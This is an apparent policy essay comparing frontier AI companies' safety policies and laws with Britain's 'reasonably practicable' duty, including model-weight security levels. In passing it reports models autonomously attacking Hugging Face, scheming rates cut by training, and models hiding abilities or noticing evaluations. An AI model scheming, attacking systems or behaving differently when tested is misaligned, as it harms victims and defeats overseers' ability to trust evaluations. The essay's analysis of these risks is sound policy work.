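The older policy uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training enough help to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

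Once these thresholds are met, OpenAI needs safeguards good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That standard sets no maximum probability and includes no comparison with cost. It could therefore be stricter than ALARP, because OpenAI cannot plead expense, or weaker, because OpenAI may decide it has done enough while an inexpensive improvement is still available.

Under its newer policy, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but again does not publish a maximum for either. The policy covers incidents that would kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. HSE's Canvey Island limit also concerns accidents that kill 50 people, but it sets a maximum yearly chance of such an accident.

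OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, its highest threshold, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards rather than abandoning the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring brought a computing overhead of about 20%. A British inspector would ask what else OpenAI could have done, and whether another 20% of overhead would have been grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevented. OpenAI's own policy lets it stop adding safeguards once it judges them sufficient.

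Other companies also rely on capability thresholds, which last only as long as the company chooses to keep them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI put specific thresholds in a draft policy and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

xAI's final policy did contain numbers. One criterion for releasing a model was that it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests that xAI wanted it to refuse. This is a test score, and it sets no limit on the chance of harm. A model that answers 1 in 20 requests for help with a minor crime poses far less danger than one that answers 1 in 20 requests for help with a pandemic.

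### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise an absolute level of safety. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic never gave a figure for those levels, but the promise did not depend on what anyone else did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the original policy Anthropic would have paused development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

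Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the total risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

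Three promises now depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
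- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards is the closest to British practice, because it takes account of cost and starts from what others in the industry already do. But a British employer may have to adopt a measure even if it would cost them much more than it cost a competitor, and must look for further improvements even if no competitor has made them. In Britain a regulator also decides which practices to recognise, whereas Anthropic judges for itself whether a rival's safeguard is better and what it would cost to copy.

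Under its promise to delay while ahead, Anthropic can stop waiting simply because it would lose ground to a rival. It does not have to show that the loss would be grossly disproportionate to the danger, or even estimate the loss.

A model meets the "highly capable" threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold increase. These figures measure the speed of research, and Anthropic has not set a comparable figure for the chance of catastrophe.

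On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* reports (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that at the end of the month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy allows Anthropic to pause in circumstances that none of the three promises covers.

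### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic also has to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the risks of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) mostly expresses the risks in words. For example, it rates the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) as "low", and severe hidden misalignment throughout a model as "very unlikely".

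Weighing a model's total risks against its total benefits differs from the reasonable practicability test, which compares the cost of the next safeguard with the risk it would remove. Suppose a model brings benefits worth £10 billion and causes expected harm of £1 billion, and a £1 million filter would prevent a tenth of that harm. A company that compared only the totals could justify releasing the model without the filter, because the benefits already exceed the harm. Under the British test the company would have to fit the filter, because it would prevent £100 million of expected harm for £1 million.

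Anthropic's policy does resemble British practice in discouraging backsliding. The company says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes to its safeguards do not significantly increase the risk, and that it will try not to lower its published safety goals merely because it has failed to meet them. HSE's rule against reverse ALARP serves a similar purpose, but a regulator can enforce it.

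### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the tools or rival models already available. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To relax its safeguards in this way, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

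Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense under a relative test, which counts only the difference a measure makes. If criminals refused by one model can immediately switch to an equally good one, a filter on the first prevents few attacks. But the same reasoning can excuse every company. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 0.1% without advanced AI, and 1.1% if at least one of five equally capable models is available to criminals. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, although withdrawing all five would reduce it by one percentage point.

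The answer also depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use different ones. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the baseline in Anthropic's threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But when Anthropic uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it compares the risks of its systems with those that other AI systems unavoidably pose at the time. The test in Meta's 2025 policy is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a capable rival model could make the answer no.

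An older baseline is usually stricter because it counts all the risk AI has added since. A baseline that moves with the market lets risk accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases can multiply the danger by 2.6 without any company breaking the rule, an increase that a fixed baseline would show.

Anthropic has promised that if it relies partly on this argument about marginal risk when the industry's total risk is high, it will publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little marginal risk.

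### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety policies that would identify when severe risks became intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the 12 policies that followed against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing wording on every point would have scored 54%.

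All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. SaferAI would have accepted a description in words, such as a scenario the company would not allow, so the low scores are not due only to missing probabilities. It argues that a company without a stated maximum still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated maximum would also show when a company weakened its standards.

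The scores rate written policies rather than conduct, so a company that broke detailed promises could still score well. SaferAI also assessed Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. And the criteria favour fixed limits on risk. A developer that promised only to do everything reasonably practicable would score poorly on risk tolerance because that promise sets no maximum level of risk, even though it might lead the developer to do more to reduce risk than its competitors.

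### What became of risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for stating a maximum level of risk in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* in 2024. A company can set capability thresholds without stating how much harm it would tolerate, so its thresholds for biology and hacking could allow very different levels of danger without anyone noticing. If the company first decided how many expected deaths or how much damage was too much, it could set both thresholds to match.

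Koessler and her colleagues favored leaving most decisions to capability thresholds for now, mainly because risk estimates were unreliable. A company that had to meet a numerical maximum for risk might also be tempted to produce a low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. They thought that regulators should ultimately set the maximum, and that it could guide decisions more directly if estimates improved.

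Companies have largely adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. OpenAI now says it estimates probabilities for several kinds of harm, which is a step towards risk thresholds, but it has not published a maximum against which outsiders could compare those estimates. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction and wants developers to make "a strong argument" for safety instead, because it says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed.

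### European law

The duty to reduce risk in the European Union's AI Act looks more demanding than the British one. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

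Lord Justice Asquith distinguished what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible, and "technically feasible" sounds closer to physically possible. Read literally, it would oblige the owner of the chemical store to fit a valve costing £500,000 a year for £2,500 worth of safety. But Article 9 covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. A court could rely on the word "reasonably" to take cost into account.

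In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that an earlier draft of the Act set an unworkable standard by requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness and allowed costs and benefits to be weighed, and they used negligence law and medical device regulation to explain what this would involve. They also argued that these judgements need public legitimacy, through guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final Act's duty to reduce risk does not mention cost, so it gives developers little help in taking cost into account.

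Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk, but the Act does not say how far. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, a company defines measurable tiers of risk for each danger, based mainly on what the model can do. It adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it explains why it is.

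The company therefore chooses the criteria that its own model must meet, though it must justify them to the EU's AI Office. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template based largely on the code, with a section on deciding whether to accept a risk and another on "similarly safe or safer models" (METR, 2025). The second section reflects a relative rule in the code, which allows a lighter assessment of a model if it is at least as safe as another model that has passed a full assessment.

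A British dutyholder also writes its own justification, but the law requires it to prove that a further measure would be grossly disproportionate. A company using the European code has to prove that a risk is acceptable, and may choose what "acceptable" means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves under the code as the public summary of the company's safety and security framework, follows this approach in promising to keep risks "within acceptable levels".

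### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards, and they must report serious incidents to the state. The law does not set a maximum risk or a minimum standard of protection. A company that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "consider" a safeguard, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

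SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came much closer to a relative duty. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing "unreasonable" risks of critical harm. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. New York's governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Neither bill mentioned gross disproportion, but under both a court might have had to decide whether a developer had done enough, not only whether it had kept its promises.

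The final New York law and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | Duty to reduce risk | Disclosure and checking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reduce risks as far as technically feasible, until what remains is acceptable | Technical documentation |
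| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate; under the code, go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Reports to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Only what the company's own policy promises | Published policy, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Published policy, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

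An auditor can check whether a developer carried out the tests it promised. But unless the law or the developer's policy specifies how much safety is enough, the auditor has no standard by which to fail a company that keeps weak promises. HSE's inspectors, by contrast, can act against an employer who has followed company policy perfectly but has not taken a reasonably practicable precaution.

Ordinary negligence law may be the closest thing to a relative test that already applies to American AI developers. Someone harmed by a model can sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care, and a court may then consider what a further precaution would have cost. Such suits have limited value against a catastrophe because they come after the harm, and damages for thousands of deaths could exceed everything the developer owns.

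Some developers want stronger laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but believes the right choices can make them "very small". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He also wants the law to control the pace of development, including through "speed limits" that would prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Such a limit would be absolute, but it would apply to the speed of research, not the probability of harm.

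## What would the duty require of a frontier AI developer?

No law yet requires frontier developers to take every reasonably practicable precaution, but several groups of safety engineers have tried to apply this test, or the methods that go with it, to AI. They differ mainly in how much of the risk they expect a developer to measure.

### Proposals from safety engineers

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for HSE, define "model risk" in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each situation the model might face, the analyst multiplies the probability of each output by the cost of the decision it leads to, and adds up the results. The paper assumes that the analyst can put a price on everything that matters.

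Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. It caught all 60 welds with the most costly defect, "lack of penetration", where metal is missing from the joint. The alternative is a human inspector who charges £350 an image. They assume the inspector never makes a mistake, to make the comparison as hard as possible for the network.

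For a sound weld, the cheapest option is a mixed method in which the network checks the image and the inspector is called in only if it flags a serious defect. This costs about £44 on average. For a cracked weld, using the inspector from the start is cheaper, at £1,350 including the repair, because the network might miss the crack, and that risk raises its average cost above £3,000. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the mixed method is better overall when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

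Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate that the owner should spend at most £5,107 on further testing that produces 100 images of welds with lack of penetration. They consider the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. If the losses were deaths and injuries and the factor were 10, the owner might have to spend about £51,000 on the same testing.

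The network missed none of those 60 welds, but the analysis still puts the chance of a miss at 1 in 64, because its statistical method starts as if each of the network's four possible answers had already occurred once. That assumption alone adds about £1,500 to an expected cost of £4,500 for each such weld. A few hundred more images would correct it. A developer estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe also has no past cases to count, but it cannot run a few hundred trials to find out how wrong its starting assumption is.

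*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) proposes a layered safety case that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". It doesn't mention ALARP, but it uses the related ideas of proportionality and tolerable residual risk. The top layer is an ethical argument that the system distributes its benefits and risks fairly, so that no group bears risk without any benefit. Lower layers cover the whole system in its setting, such as a hospital, and then the AI model inside it.

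This approach produces figures for a system with one purpose. For example, a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, proposed sudden large dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors. After the researchers changed its training to penalise such jumps, the rate fell to 8%. An inspector would next ask how much it would cost to get closer to 3%, but the example does not include that information.

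General-purpose models are harder to assess because, on the York view, nobody can properly judge a safety risk without knowing where and how people will use the system. Habli and colleagues make an exception for behaviour that is worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. They want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that models don't behave in these ways, which is closer to a prohibition than to weighing cost against risk.

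Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI and accept careful reasoning in words. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases so far are mostly based on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one check among many. Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep a log of hazards from before training until the model's retirement. Starting before training matters for reasonable practicability because some measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, are available only early on.

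They let a "risk owner" decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, they cite research in which extra training cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest. Under the British duty, the developer would first have to show that lowering the rate further would be grossly disproportionate.

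### Protecting model weights from theft

Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's supervision and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, could strip out its safeguards and pass it on. If the duty applied, the developer would first have to list its options. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues of RAND, an American research institute, set them out in 2024 as five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises:

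| Level | Attackers whom the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | The world's most capable hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The list should also include options outside this scale, such as storing fewer copies of the weights, or not training the model yet.

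The next step is to find good practice. No regulator has recognised a standard for protecting weights as satisfying a duty like the British one. The RAND levels are a researchers' framework, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is a first version. Competitors' practice is easier to establish, at least roughly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security among the common elements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise security against criminal gangs and insiders, and others have made no public promise about security.

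Practice appears to fall slightly short of those promises. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that both companies are at or just below level 3. On this evidence, the duty is clear up to level 3. A developer that had not reached it would need a very good reason, since the leading companies are already close and some developers promise that much. This conclusion does not depend on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

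Level 4 is different. Suppose that moving up from level 3 costs £1 billion and lowers the chance that a foreign state steals a particular model from 20% to 5%. A stolen model might contribute to a disaster that kills a million people. A pessimist puts the chance of that, if a theft occurs, at 1 in 1,000, and an optimist puts it at 1 in a million. With £2 million for each death prevented and a factor of 10, the calculation is:

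| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented | 150 | 0.15 |
| Benefit | £300 million | £300,000 |
| Most the developer might have to spend | £3 billion | £3 million |
| Must it pay £1 billion for level 4? | Yes | No |

The choice of disproportion factor also matters. On the pessimist's figures, the upgrade costs 3.3 times its benefit, so a developer could refuse it if the only test were plain proportionality.

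It is also uncertain whether an adversary needs the weights at all. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from American security agencies about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If distillation would cause more than two thirds of the danger anyway, the benefit falls below £100 million even on the pessimist's estimate, and the developer may refuse.

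The developer's own savings could justify the upgrade without any estimate of the risk of catastrophe. HSE subtracts a dutyholder's savings from the cost of a measure, and preventing a theft would protect the developer's sales. If a theft would cost the developer £4 billion in lost sales, the upgrade saves it £600 million on average and the net cost falls to £400 million. If the loss would exceed about £6.7 billion, the upgrade pays for itself and even the optimist should want it. A developer that tells investors its lead over rivals is worth much more than that could hardly argue that losing the lead would cost it little.

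The developer must then record why it rejected the stronger options. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new hacking methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer was secure enough for its most capable models. This describes the gap candidly but would not meet the British duty, which requires the record to compare the cost of closing the gap with the danger. Competitors being no better does not show that stronger security is too expensive.

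Lack of time is a good reason for not having level 5 today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly but would probably need years to secure buildings and hardware supply chains. This does not excuse a developer from starting, and Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on steps that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities and ordering hardware. The developer would also have to explain why it should not hold back its most dangerous models in the meantime. Anthropic has shown that some delay is possible. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January.

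The burden of proof could decide the case when the pessimist and the optimist cannot persuade each other. Anthropic disputes the security ratings because RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That objection is fair if a critic has to prove that the company is insecure. But if Anthropic had to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, the lack of access would count against it, because only Anthropic could supply the missing evidence.

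### Conditions that Britain takes for granted

All of this requires an inspector who can read the developer's record and challenge it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that developers police their own safety and that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. It would place independent examiners inside the companies, as American regulators do with large banks. A regulator able to challenge the company is among the conditions of the British system that are furthest from being met, although a government could create one by hiring people and giving them legal powers.

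The record of accidents is growing, but it contains only small ones. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. These incidents help a developer find weaknesses, but they are a poor basis for estimating the chance of a disaster. A chemical company can estimate the frequency of a rare explosion by combining the failure rates of valves and alarms that have been in use for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

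The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because if ten developers each faced a 5% chance of theft a year, there would still be a 21% chance of no thefts in three years. Thefts may also have gone undetected, since a competent spy would try to leave no trace.

Good practice is not settled either, and a few competitors could settle it at a level that suits them. If a regulator accepted whatever the leading companies do, good practice for protecting weights would now be roughly level 3. No company would be keen to improve first, because any improvement it made might become compulsory. This is the opposite of the ratchet that Fingleton described in nuclear power. A company that already had level 4 might instead lobby to make it compulsory, partly to burden its rivals.

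The companies need to take part in the process because they know most about what works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants developing a standard, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security officials, security researchers, chip suppliers and data centre operators. This is a wider group than a few competitors, and its target is well above what the leading companies do today. A regulator could also check the standard before recognising it, as HSE does.

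Dutyholders are comparatively easy to identify, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and each controls its model's weights at first. Responsibility becomes less clear once a data centre owner stores the weights, a contractor has access to them, or another business builds the model into its own product. British law already gives each employer at a shared worksite a duty over what it controls, so this difficulty seems manageable. The difficulty is much greater when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer change what people do with the model.

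Whether the available measures work depends on the danger. Ordinary computer security is a mature field, and a developer that restricts access to its weights can be fairly confident of making theft harder. However, *AI Security Priorities* counts protection against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Measures meant to change a model's behaviour are harder to judge, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment, acknowledging that its models may notice evaluations more often than it believes. So even if everyone agrees about the size of the danger, a developer cannot be sure how much these measures reduce it.

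### Duty, ceiling or licence

Britain's nuclear operators are subject to the relative duty, legal dose limits and a site licence together. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI could adopt the duty alone, add a fixed limit on risk, or add a licence that a regulator can refuse.

With the duty alone, lawmakers could act without first agreeing on a numerical risk limit. An inspector could begin with a developer that gave contractors careless access to its strongest model, regardless of what either believed about extinction risk. The duty would also become more demanding as security equipment got cheaper. But it could leave the public facing a large risk. On the pessimist's figures, a developer at level 3 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths through a stolen model. If level 4 cost £5 billion instead of £1 billion, the developer could stay at level 3 without breaching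 the duty. It could also keep the model if abandoning it would cost more than £4 billion.

Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, that developer would have to pay for level 4, which lowers the risk to 1 in 20,000, or give up the model. People at risk would then have minimum protection regardless of the developer's costs. The ceiling's main weakness is that the developer has a reason to hire the optimist, who puts the same risk at 1 in 5 million and would approve the model without any upgrade. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports risk thresholds but acknowledges that they are not commonly used for AI.

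Lawmakers could instead write the ceiling in terms that an inspector can check, for example by banning models above a certain level of hacking ability unless the developer has level 4 security. Somebody would still have to judge how dangerous that ability is, but only once. Companies should not set the ceiling themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an established method that starts from how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This protects the organisation, but the public could suffer far more harm.

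The best argument for licensing is that a regulator can refuse a licence when the developer has not made a convincing safety case, without having to prove that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. The regulator could also consider questions that a company's calculation leaves out, such as whether the benefits justify the model at all and how many other developers are taking the same risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a common scale of hazards with required safeguards at each level, modelled on American rules for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A regulator could use this scale to decide when to grant a licence.

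Amodei has proposed something like a partial licence. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

A licence's main weakness is that it depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. Unless the law defines a convincing argument, the outcome may vary with who is in office and how much the government wants the model. Governments already have a strong interest in these decisions. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes AI companies deciding case by case who may use their models, while the US government asserts control through an export directive. Licensing can also protect established companies from newcomers, and InfoQ quotes a reader who accuses Anthropic of wanting a bank-style federal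 charter for that reason.

If a developer needs a licence only to release a model, the regulator's decision comes too late to prevent theft of the weights, which are worth stealing as soon as training ends. To protect them, the regulator would have to license the training itself, before anyone could test what the finished model can do.
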